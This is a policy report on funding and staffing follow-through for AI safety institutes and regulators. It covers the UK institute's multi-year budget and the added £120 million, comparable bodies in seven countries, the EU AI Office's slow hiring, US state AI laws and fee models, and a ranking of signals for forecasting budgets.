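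In its footnotes, DSIT explained that the AI institute's money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations". For the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, it promised to look for chances to add more, although ARIA's budget was already due to rise from £184 million to £400 million. ARIA has its own act of Parliament, which stops ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. This fits the political view, but ARIA was also at an earlier stage of its growth. It had spent only about £31 million in 2024–25, so the law had not produced much early spending.

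DSIT also warned that all the figures were "a guide". It planned to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspent and reduce investment that was not achieving the expected results. The settlement therefore binds the Treasury and DSIT to the department's total budget much more firmly than it binds DSIT to any one institute's budget.

A budget that stays flat in cash terms also loses value as prices rise. Assuming 2% inflation, we convert a later sum into 2025–26 prices by dividing it by 1.02 for each year after 2025–26. The £60 million for 2029–30 is then worth £60 million ÷ 1.02⁴ = £55.4 million, 16% less than the £66 million of 2025–26.

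| £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in cash | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| In 2025–26 prices | 66.0 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |

Most of the loss comes from the cut in the first year. Inflation then reduces the budget's value by a little more than £1 million a year. The institute competes with AI companies for staff, so its costs could plausibly rise by 4% a year instead. The final budget would then buy only what £51.3 million bought at the start, a 22% loss that would make it hard to "maintain current operations".

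Adjusted for 2% inflation, the four payments come to £228.5 million, so a government that paid exactly what it promised would have a money ratio of 0.95. This ratio compares payments only with the promise, so a forecaster also needs to compare them with the previous budget to see the reduction.

### The plan against the yearly estimates

DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* raised the institute's budget for the year from the planned £66 million to a final £69.0 million, an increase of 4.5%. Six of the nine lines in the October table, including the institute's, had final budgets within 5% of their original figures. The other three changed by between 17% and 83%, mostly because the department moved money to other bodies or payments slipped from one year to another. The institute may still have spent less than £69.0 million, since that figure is its final budget and not its actual spending.

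The cut went ahead as planned. In May 2026 DSIT (2026) listed £60 million for 2026–27, which was £9.0 million (13.0%) less than the previous year's final budget, while the department's total research spending rose by 3.5%. DSIT explained that the reduction was "in line with the Spending Review settlement". In this case the multi-year plan made the cut easier to carry out, because nobody had to defend it again.

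The same document reports no difference between the estimate for 2026–27 and the spending review. The two figures had to match because DSIT took both from its October 2025 plan, according to the footnotes to the two columns, so the match doesn't prove that the plan held.

Staff numbers are a better sign that the institute is real. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) wrote that the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff" and tested more than 30 advanced models. The count excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams. NIST, by comparison, planned 82 full-time equivalents for all its AI work in fiscal 2026. Without a published target for technical posts, we can't calculate a staff ratio for the UK institute. Its budget of £69.0 million comes to as much as £690,000 per technical employee, so much of the money must go to other things, such as computing and outside research.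 The institute could cut that spending before cutting any testers' jobs.

The UK institute is far larger than the American centre, but its budget was no better protected against losing value. The budget lost 11% of its purchasing power between the April 2025 allocation and the 2026–27 plan. The US ceiling of $10 million lost about 6% over two years of yearly appropriations.

The British system's advantage was timing. Parliament votes departments an advance before each financial year begins, so the institute could start April 2026 with money. It also had a published figure for each of the next four years, so it could offer a researcher a three-year contract with some confidence. NIST's managers did not have a budget for fiscal 2026 until almost four months into the year.

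### An extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026 the government abandoned flat funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million" for the institute, and the new chancellor, John Healey, included it in his first Budget four days later. If the institute receives all of the extra money by March 2030, the £240 million plan will grow by 50% to £360 million.

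The effect on the yearly budget depends on how the Treasury spreads the money, which its announcement did not make clear. It gave a yearly amount for a different item in the package, £10 million a year to study AI's effect on jobs, but only a total for the institute. Three possible schedules would give very different budgets:

| If the £120m covers | Added each year | Yearly budget | Rise from £60m |
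|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30m | £90m | 50% |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40m | £100m | 67% |
| 2027–28 and 2028–29 only | £60m | £120m | 100% |

Under the second schedule, the 2029–30 budget would be £92.4 million in 2025–26 prices, 40% above the £66 million for 2025–26. Under the third, it would drop back to £60 million unless a later decision filled the gap. Saying that Britain has doubled the institute's funding therefore assumes the most generous schedule.

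The increase is the best evidence so far that alarm about AI can lead a government to give an existing safety body more money. The announcement came about three months after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the two, reporting that security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put pressure on governments. As of May, DSIT had recorded no extra Treasury money since the spending review, so the government probably decided on the increase later.

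This evidence is inconclusive because other things changed in the same months. Healey had replaced Rachel Reeves, the chancellor who set the flat plan, and a new chancellor has reasons to announce something different. The release of the Mythos model had also alarmed governments about cyberattacks. DSIT may also have asked for more money before July, which can't be ruled out because the Treasury does not publish departments' bids.

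The rest of the package partly supports the symbolic view. If politicians prefer founding bodies to enlarging them, new bodies should have received most of the money. The announcement included £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. Together these three get £210 million, but the existing institute gets more than any one of them.

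The new unit's work also seems close to the institute's. If the two compete for the same specialists, some of the £40 million could go to higher salaries instead of more staff. They might also compete for funding in the next spending review, when a minister looking for savings could ask why Britain needs both.

The British increase also weakens one explanation for the American centre's difficulties, namely that it has only an acting director, which makes it harder to argue for money. The AI Security Institute has also listed an interim director on its website, but it had other senior advocates. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had led it since the taskforce, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Such access may matter more than having a permanent director.

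The £120 million has only been announced so far. The Supplementary Estimate due in early 2027 should show whether any of it arrives in 2026–27, and the following Main Estimate should give the first full-year figure. If the 2027–28 budget is still about £60 million, the Treasury has either delayed the money or used it to replace funding the department was already providing.

### Institutes in seven other countries

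Other governments made smaller promises, and many gave no separate sum. A dash in the table means there is no confirmed public figure. For countries other than Britain, the last column describes the position in 2025, which later budgets may have changed.

| Country | First announced | Sum announced | Period | Sum budgeted | Staff | Legal basis | Latest confirmed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
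| Britain | April 2023, as a taskforce | £100m, later £240m | £240m over 4 years | £69.0m for 2025–26, £60m for 2026–27 | Over 100 technical | Part of a department | Operating in late 2026, £120m more announced |
| Canada | April 2024 | C$50m | 5 years | – | – | Part of a department | Operating |
| Japan | December 2023 | – | – | – | – | Part of a public IT agency | Operating |
| South Korea | May 2024 | – | – | – | About 30 planned | Named in the national AI law | Operating |
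| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50m, promised in 2022 | – | – | – | University centre | Operating |
| India | January 2025 | 204.6m rupees for a wider programme | 5 years | – | – | Government mission | Being set up |
| France | January 2025 | – | – | – | – | No separate legal body | Operating as a partnership |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9m | – | – | – | Part of a department | Due to open in early 2026 |

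Canada is the closest match to Britain because it also promised a fixed sum over several years. Its C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the UK institute's planned budget. The yearly amount is flat in cash terms unless the government arranged for the payments to rise. Canada's institute survived a change of prime minister in March 2025, when Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau. But both are Liberals, and a rival party taking office, which has not happened yet, would be a harder test.

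South Korea has faced that test. Its institute opened in November 2024, a week before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached him, his opponent Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025, and the institute continued. It also has the firmest legal position of the eight, because the national AI law, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an institute of this kind. But the law doesn't require the minister to run one, and even a legally required body can go unfunded for years, as the Chemical Safety Board did.

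Countries could join the international network of AI safety institutes without having an institute. Australia was a founding member in November 2024 but did not announce its own institute until a year later. A researcher who measured success by network membership would have counted Australia as a success before it had an institute to fund.

### New money and new titles

The totals in the table mean different things because the eight institutes began in different ways. Britain, Canada and Australia each announced money for a new organisation, while Singapore named its existing Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, as its national AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million to study technologies such as privacy protection. Many lists show that S$50 million beside the institute's name, but none of it can be a response to the AI summits, which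 began later.

France formed its institute, INESIA, by linking existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute, the national testing laboratory and a group of government data experts. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry direct it. France announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, when the country had no full budget for the year because parliament had brought down the government in December. A partnership of existing bodies could begin without waiting for a new budget line, which the timing suggests was one attraction of the design.

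Japan and South Korea chose a middle course, each putting its institute inside a large public agency that could supply offices, administration and some of the staff. India planned its institute as a network of universities and other partners under its national AI programme, which ministers had approved in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees over five years. The part of the programme for safe and trusted AI, which includes the institute, had a budget of 204.6 million rupees (about $2.4 million), or 0.2% of the total.

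To tell new money from relabelled money, we can ask what the host organisation would have spent if the government had never announced an institute. If Singapore's centre would have received the same S$50 million anyway, naming it the country's institute added nothing to its budget. If a Japanese agency moved ten employees from other work to AI testing, the country gained testers without increasing public spending. The transfer may still be valuable, because ten experienced people can start at once, while a new Australian institute has to recruit.

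Relabelled bodies may also be harder to close because, on the incremental view, they already have the base that a new body lacks. If the AI title goes out of fashion, the Singapore centre can return to its older work, and France's testing laboratory will still have other things to test. But a body's survival is weak evidence of commitment to AI safety, since its AI work may stop while its other work continues. For these countries, a forecaster should count the people who work on AI testing and disregard the body's name.

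For seven of the eight countries, we can't yet calculate how much of the promised money arrived. Britain's record looks better partly because its department publishes a line for the institute every year. The other institutes may have done just as well or much worse.

### Do parliamentary systems follow through better?

Parliamentary systems should be more likely to fund their commitments, the argument goes, because the people who announce the money also control the vote on it. In Britain only ministers can propose spending, and the House of Commons can't increase a request and almost never refuses one. Healey could therefore promise £120 million in October with little doubt that Parliament would approve it. In April the American president asked Congress for $27 million for the US centre, and Congress had not decided by early December.

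Thomson and colleagues' results on election pledges point the same way for single-party governments like Britain's, but coalitions did worse. A parliamentary system without a stable majority can be as slow as Congress, as France's missing budget showed. (France also has a directly elected president, so it is a mixed case.)

A separately elected president is not always an obstacle either. Under South Korea's constitution, the National Assembly needs the executive's consent to increase any item of spending or create a new one. This gives a Korean president some of the control over the budget that a British prime minister has. The deciding factor seems to be whether the legislature can rewrite the budget, which the US Congress can do more freely than almost any other legislature.

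Even so, the comparison between Healey's £120 million and the president's $27 million is unfair to the United States. A president's request becomes public before Congress decides, while a British department's bid goes to the Treasury in private and the public hears only about the successful ones. Suppose each government considers ten AI projects and funds four. Follow-through would look like 100% in Britain, where ministers announce only the four funded projects, but 40% in the United States, where all ten requests are public.

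Critics of the parliamentary argument reply that a later government can use the same control to cut quickly. For example, within a month of the 2024 election, Britain's new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced: £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. It argued that the Conservatives had never set the money aside. Ministers did not need a vote to decline to go ahead.

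The American political system makes it harder to close a government body. Congress, for example, has repeatedly refused to close the Chemical Safety Board. A British prime minister with a majority could probably have closed a similar board at the first attempt, although if the board had its own statute, the law would also have had to change.

A government that can cut funding quickly can also restore it. By June 2025 the British government was promising a twentyfold expansion of the same research resource, according to Civil Service World. The institute escaped the 2024 cuts. It already had staff, was testing models and cost much less than a supercomputer, and Labour had supported its work while in opposition. The shelved projects were mostly future contracts, which are easier to stop than an organisation that has begun to produce results.

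Which of the two effects is larger depends on how many changes of government a body has to survive. In an invented example, a parliamentary system funds 90% of the bodies it announces, but each new government closes 30% of those it inherits. A system with a strong legislature funds only 50%, but each new government closes 10%.

| Share of announced bodies still funded | Parliamentary | Strong legislature |
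|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 50% |
| After one change of government | 63% | 45% |
| After two | 44% | 41% |
| After three | 31% | 36% |

With these numbers, the parliamentary system is well ahead for the first few years, but its lead disappears by the third change of government. Nobody has measured the real rates for AI bodies, which are too new to have been through more than one or two changes of government. Cavalieri found large budget jumps in all 30 European countries in the data, most of them parliamentary, which is a further reason to doubt that parliamentary systems keep budgets steady.

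HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to another spending review in 2027, when ministers could reconsider the later years of the UK institute's plan. A general election must follow by August 2029, five months into the plan's final year. A forecast for 2027–28 can therefore rely heavily on the published figures once the Treasury has divided up the £120 million. But the review or a new government could change the figure for 2029–30, and the institute still has no law of its own to slow such a change.

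## Does money become staff? Hiring rules, the EU AI Office and US state regulators

The UK institute has a published budget for every year to March 2030, but it still has to find qualified people, persuade them to accept a government salary and get permission to appoint them. Many public bodies secure funding and then struggle with these steps. A legal duty to supervise companies might help, because a body can't do that work without staff. The EU AI Office and the offices that enforce three new US state laws have such duties, but most AI institutes don't.

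### Why funded posts stay empty

Pay is the most visible obstacle to hiring. In 2025 the EU AI Office advertised jobs at a lightly taxed $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million, so even at the top of the office's range they would take a pay cut of almost 90%. The normal US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000. Some specialists accept the loss because they care about the work, but low pay still reduces the number of candidates and makes it easier for companies to hire away the best staff later.

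Governments can make exceptions to their hiring rules for scarce skills. Nextgov's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024) mentions extra pay and "direct hire" authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual competition. But some laws limit how many people an agency can appoint on special terms. If a centre wanted 34 specialists but could make only ten special appointments (an invented limit), it would have to recruit the other 24 on ordinary terms, however large its budget. Representative Obernolte's withdrawn amendment on the US centre's technical staff may therefore have mattered as much as the one on its funding.

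Slow recruitment loses candidates too. The EU AI Office took several months to hire people, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some applicants took other jobs while they waited. A security clearance, the background check that a tester needs before seeing secret information, can add many months. Slow hiring also leaves established bodies with empty posts, because staff keep leaving. If a body has 100 posts, a fifth of its staff leave every year and each replacement takes six months, about nine posts will be empty at any time. If each replacement takes a year, about 17 will be empty.

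Some bodies avoid the wait by borrowing staff from a university or another agency, which often keeps paying them. The body can then report a full team with no secure posts, and the lender can take its people back when it gets busier. A forecaster should count borrowed staff separately.

### Money that the executive doesn't use

A hiring freeze stops recruitment no matter how much money the legislature has provided. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025. New employees made up no more than 2% of the workforce at the science agencies that year, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). NIST shrank by 17% as more than 700 people left. Only about 80 of them took the government's offer of continued pay in return for resigning, and federal data show no completed formal layoffs at the agency.

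These figures imply that NIST had about 4,000 employees, so a 2% hiring rate would have meant about 80 hires across the whole agency. The 34 people NIST wants to hire for AI work in fiscal 2027 would equal more than two-fifths of that number.

Congress funded staffing across the government at roughly the same level in 2025 as in 2024, according to *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, a report from the think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The administration cut staff anyway, without seeking Congress's approval, and redirected some of the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that federal hiring was picking up again, although officials expected the government to stay far smaller than before.

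A president can also withhold money openly. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and may withhold the money for up to 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree, the president must release the money. This protection is weak late in the fiscal year, because some appropriations expire before the 45 days end. In August 2025 President Trump used this timing to withhold about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of it.

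NIST's research money is less vulnerable to this tactic because it doesn't expire. But an AI centre can still lose a year of recruitment to a delay, and Congress may not notice if an agency is just slow to advertise jobs.

### The federal AI hiring drive

The US government had already tried to overcome its recruitment problems on a large scale. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI began a "talent surge" to bring specialists into federal agencies. The order also set up the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, made up of White House and personnel officials. The task force reported its progress in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

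Applications for AI-related posts more than doubled in early 2024 compared with the same months of recent years, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Agencies had hired over 150 specialists by April 2024 and over 200 by July. The federal personnel agency, OPM (2024), put the total after about a year at more than 250.

Government Executive (2024) reported that agencies intended to hire more than 500 additional people by the end of fiscal 2025, and Nextgov found that they needed over 350 beyond those. Between April and October 2024, the total grew by about 17 people a month. At that rate, agencies would have added about 290 by September 2025, less than 60% of the planned 500, even without a change of government. Applications had increased, but this had not removed the delays inside the agencies.

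Most of the people they did hire soon left. Bennett reports in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that Angelica Quirarte, an official who had helped recruit about 250 of them, estimated in April 2025 that about 10% were still in the federal government. That would be about 25 people. This is one person's estimate, and Quirarte had resigned after 23 days under the new administration. But even if three times as many had stayed, the government would have lost 70% of the group within months.

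The new staff were easy to remove. Many were on probation, which typically lasts a year, or on fixed-term contracts. Others worked in two technology offices that the administration took over or closed. Any agency that expands quickly has this weakness. If 80 of its 100 employees joined in the past year, dismissing everyone on probation would remove 80% of its staff, compared with 10% at an older agency of the same size with ten new employees. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) reports that the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST alone.

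The administration still supported AI. In the same month as Quirarte's estimate, the White House budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience building and using AI systems. The dismissals followed from general rules about which employees were easiest to fire, so a forecaster who looked only at the new administration's enthusiasm for AI would not have predicted them.

The drive is also an imperfect comparison for a safety institute, because many of its recruits worked on public services, such as cutting waiting times at Social Security. It is better evidence about the federal hiring system than about commitment to AI safety. *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that agencies had fully met all 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements that it checked, including organising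 the task force. Agencies could meet all 13 without reaching the hiring target, so meeting them is weak evidence that the planned hiring happened.

### The EU AI Office reaches its target two years late

The European Union's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office does this work. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Law Society expected them to be in place when the office began work on 16 June.

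The office took about two more years to reach that number. The counts below come from Voss, a German member of the European Parliament; Transformer; Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*; and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

| Date | Whole office | Working on the AI Act | Further posts planned |
|---|---|---|---|
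| Around the end of 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | – |
| September 2025 | Over 125 | – | 35 by the end of 2025 |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit alone | – |
| August 2026 | – | 71 in two units | About 40 during 2027 |

The staff ratio rose from about 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1 by June 2026, but the 140 staff include people who promote AI research and its use in industry and health care. A company that builds a dangerous model will mostly deal with the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, which together had half of the 140 staff.

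Staffing still grew faster where the office had legal duties. Staff working on the AI Act rose from about 30 to 71, while the rest of the office grew from about 55 to about 70. Voss may have counted the 30 more narrowly than the Commission counted the 71, so the true difference in growth could be smaller. Even so, the difference suggests that the approaching deadlines brought more staff to enforcement than the office's general growth would have.

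The Commission's hiring plans were too optimistic. In September 2025 it wanted to hire 35 more people for the AI Office within about four months, bringing the total to 160. Nine months later it had added only about 15. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that in November the Commission planned another 53 posts, partly to centralise enforcement.

News reports can also describe new posts as if they were already filled. On 31 July, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts that Politis expects to become available during 2027. If the two units grow only as fast as the whole office did after September 2025, they will gain about 20 people during 2027 rather than 40.

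Several hiring rules explain the delays. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI specialists. The Commission is also under pressure to balance the nationalities of 27 countries, and its pay scales are rigid. In its budget proposal for 2028 to 2034, the Commission said that a past 5% staff cut had limited its ability to respond to urgent needs, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

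Senior posts stayed empty the longest. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the Centre for Future Generations complained after the office's first 100 days that it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. Both posts were still vacant in September 2025, nine months after applications for the adviser's post closed. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, as chief scientific adviser. An office without these people can hire junior testers but will struggle to decide which models to investigate.

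The AI Office's legal duty to enforce did not make up for its disadvantages in hiring and funding. The UK institute, which has no enforcement duty, had about 250 staff in August 2025, twice as many as the whole AI Office. It could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it that year. It also had more money. Transformer cites €46.5 million for the AI Office and £100 million in starting funds for the UK institute, though the two sums probably cover different periods.

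### Powers before people

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit that would evaluate the most advanced models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that counted about 40 and found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

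The office has nevertheless started to use its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. A few lawyers can write such requests, but checking the technical answers takes more people, so the number of completed evaluations would be better evidence of the office's capacity.

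More staff would not resolve doubts about the AI Office's legal powers. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act over the Hugging Face break-in. A panel of 60 independent experts can also advise the office on difficult cases without filling permanent posts.

Opinions differ on how many people the office needs. Voss wanted more than 200 working on the AI Act, nearly three times the 71 it had in August 2026. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on the Czech business site AI Founders. If their baseline is the same 36 people that Stan counted, the enforcement staff would have to grow by about 45% a year for four years.

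Meanwhile, the legislature keeps changing the office's workload. The AI omnibus, a recent law, made the office the only supervisor of many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. The same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 at the earliest. So if a regulator isn't ready, politicians can move a legal deadline instead of hiring more people, though governments had other reasons for this delay, including fears about competitiveness.

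### National authorities and a missed deadline

National regulators, rather than the AI Office, oversee most AI systems. The AI Act required each of the 27 member states to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, to give them adequate money and staff, and to report to the Commission on those resources.

Some governments were still asking for more time long after the deadline for deciding national supervisory structures. In comments on the omnibus from early 2026, published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland asked the other governments to consider a German suggestion to postpone that deadline or give governments a pause before the Commission took legal action against them. This suggests that not every country was ready.

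There seems to be no complete public count of the countries that have both named and funded their authorities. Counting only those that have named one would overstate readiness, because a government can give AI duties to its telecoms or data protection regulator without adding any staff posts.

The Commission can take a government that misses a deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The process usually takes years, and it works best against a clear failure such as not naming an authority. It would be much harder to prove that an authority with three employees should have had eight.

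### Three state laws and two ways to pay

American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers while Congress debates a national law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar but also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

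California's SB 53 gives the work to existing offices. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't charge developers a fee or set a minimum number of staff, so the attorney general's lawyers must fit AI cases in alongside other work unless the legislature adds money. The law also provides for a public computing cluster, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

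New York's amended act places a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets the department recover the office's costs from large AI developers. The attorney general brings the court cases. Illinois will rely partly on private auditors, so it should need fewer technical staff. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the state will still need people who can recognise a poor audit.

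None of the three states appears to have published a confirmed headcount or budget for this work, so nobody can yet calculate their staff ratios. Comparing New York and California in 2027 could show whether fees help with staffing. If they do, New York's office should have its own full-time technical staff by the end of 2027, while California may still depend on officials with other duties.

### How fees work and how they fail

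The simplest way to charge developers is a fixed registration fee. Suppose an office costs $6 million a year and charges each of eight developers $500,000. It collects only $4 million, and if two developers merge, it loses another $500,000. New York's financial regulator already uses another method, called an assessment, which divides the regulator's actual costs among the companies. With an assessment, the office in this example would collect the full $6 million however many companies there were, and if one left, the others would pay more.

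This protects the office from some of the problems that the US centre faces. The office doesn't have to compete with other laboratories for the same money, and its supporters don't have to find another programme to cut. The companies also have a reason to want competent staff, since they pay for them and will have to deal with them.

A fee-funded office is still subject to political control. A state legislature usually has to approve spending from a fee account, and it can cap the fee. If the cap were $4 million, the office in the example would need $2 million from general taxes or have to leave about a third of its posts empty. A hiring freeze may apply to fee-funded posts even if the account has enough money to pay for them. Legislatures sometimes move surplus fee money into the general budget.

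The greater danger is that a regulator comes to depend on the companies it supervises. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a single bank, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of its budget. Banks could also switch to another regulator, so the office had a financial reason to keep them happy. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office soon afterwards.

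AI developers can't switch to another regulator so easily, because the state laws apply to them wherever they are based. But there are far fewer large AI developers than banks, and one of them might pay a third of the assessment. They could lobby together for a low cap or for a federal law that overrides the states, such as the framework that Obernolte and Trahan have drafted. If such a law cancelled New York's rules, the office could lose both its duties and its income at once. An assessment therefore gives an office steadier money from year to year but doesn't protect it if the law ends.

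### Duties, deadlines or announced sums?

The cases with staff figures differ in money, legal duties and freedom to hire:

| | Money | Legal duty | Hiring rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Large, set for several years | None | Higher pay, nearly any nationality for many roles | Over 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Smaller | Strong, with deadlines | Rigid pay, EU citizens only | 71 staff in two enforcement units |
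| US hiring drive | Mostly agencies' own budgets | Executive order | Faster hiring, some extra pay | Over 250 hired, perhaps 25 left |

Announced funding predicted staffing well in Britain, where the institute was free to hire the people it wanted. It would have been a much weaker predictor at NIST, which left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in fiscal 2025. Funding limits how many staff a body can have, and hiring rules determine how quickly it approaches that limit.

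Duties and deadlines seem to affect how staff are assigned more than how easily they are recruited. The AI Office added enforcement staff faster than other staff, but it still took two years to reach the Commission's own target. The national authorities are weaker evidence that deadlines work, since some governments responded to a missed deadline by asking to postpone it. A duty may matter more later, when a new Commission wants savings. Closing the safety unit would leave the Commission with legal obligations it couldn't meet, whereas a British minister could shrink the UK institute without breaking any law.

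Three cases are too few to separate these effects. Britain also had a head start, a large pool of AI researchers in London, and an institute chair who could speak directly to ministers. The AI Office might have grown just as slowly with British hiring rules, because few specialists want to move to Brussels. The two moves from the AI Office to the UK institute are only weak evidence that the rules mattered.

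The number of people a newly funded body hired in the past six months would be more useful to a forecaster than its budget or legal duties, because it already reflects the effects of pay, delays and any hiring freeze. New York's office has no hiring record yet. The fee is a good reason to expect money for posts there, but the first job advertisements will be better evidence that the state intends to fill them.

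## Signals of follow-through and a forecast worked through

Recent hiring is good evidence about a body that already has money, but forecasters often have to rely on signs that appear before the money does. The table ranks nine of these signs, strongest first, by how much each should change a forecast of next year's funding. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured all nine on the same set of bodies.

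| Signal | View behind it | A case for it | A case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already in the base | Incremental | Chemical Safety Board, funded despite requests for zero | Office of Technology Assessment, closed after more than 20 years of funding |
| Named line in the appropriation itself | Political | NIST's manufacturing partnership, kept by House appropriators | National Endowment for the Arts, cut by a third in a House bill |
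| Request from the executive | Incremental and political | Export-control bureau's rise in 2026 | US centre's failed $50 million request for 2025 |
| Supporter on the appropriating committee | Political | Senator Lautenberg and the Chemical Safety Board in 1997 | Office of Technology Assessment's $6 million, passed by the House but left out of the final law |
| Survival of a change of government | Political | UK institute after the 2024 election | Interstate Commerce Commission, abolished after more than a century |
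| Permanent head and permanent posts | Political | Export-control bureau | UK institute, promised £120 million more under an interim director |
| Legal duty with a deadline | Political | EU AI Office's enforcement units | EU governments that asked to postpone their deadline |
| Fee income | Political | New York's financial regulator | US Office of Thrift Supervision, abolished after the 2008 crisis |
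| Organised group that would protest a cut | Political and symbolic | Veterans' medical care, funded under an expired law | Campaigners' 2026 letter for NIST, followed by a proposed cut |

In a ten-year forecast, legal duties and organised defenders should rank higher, because base funding can disappear in one hostile year. The last row ranks low only because AI institutes have few defenders as determined as veterans are.

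The punctuated view contributes no signal because it predicts how often budgets jump but not which budget will jump next.

### Why the leading signals rank where they do

In the 2027 House bill, a NIST programme with its own budget line fared better than the laboratories, which share a single sum. The president asked Congress to end the programme, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centres that help small manufacturers, and to remove 89 NIST posts with it. Gates and Szakal show that the House committee kept the partnership's full $175 million but gave the laboratories 14% less than in 2026. The separate line may explain only part of the difference, since the partnership's local customers also give members of Congress a reason to defend it.

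A body can have a protected amount of funding without having its own account. In its 2027 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee gives the government's trade agency $590 million and requires that "not less than $16,400,000" go to enforcing duties on unfairly priced or subsidised Chinese goods. A similar sentence for the US centre would set a minimum in law, replacing the maximum set in report language.

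A US president's budget request is a poor predictor of cuts. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave all five agencies in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested. It also rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. A request for an increase is more useful evidence because it means the body's department and the White House have agreed to the money, and only Congress can still refuse it.

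Supporters matter most when they sit on the committee that provides the money. Brian Babin, the House Science Committee's chairman, wants more money for the centre, but his committee can't appropriate it. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is the top Democrat on the subcommittee that drafts NIST's budget. *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks Announce Over $50 Million for Maryland Public Safety*, from his office, lists 39 Maryland projects, worth $58.7 million, that the state's two senators secured in the fiscal 2026 bill. NIST has laboratories in Maryland, so Van Hollen has a local reason to defend the agency. But he could serve that local interest by funding any NIST programme in the state, including the ones that would lose money to the centre.

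### Warning signs

A government that says a body will work "within existing resources" has announced a task but no new money. The host agency must fund the work by doing less of something else, and the managers whose budgets shrink will want their money back the following year. The phrase "subject to the availability of appropriations", used in one of the bills for the US centre, is a milder warning because it at least implies that funding will be requested.

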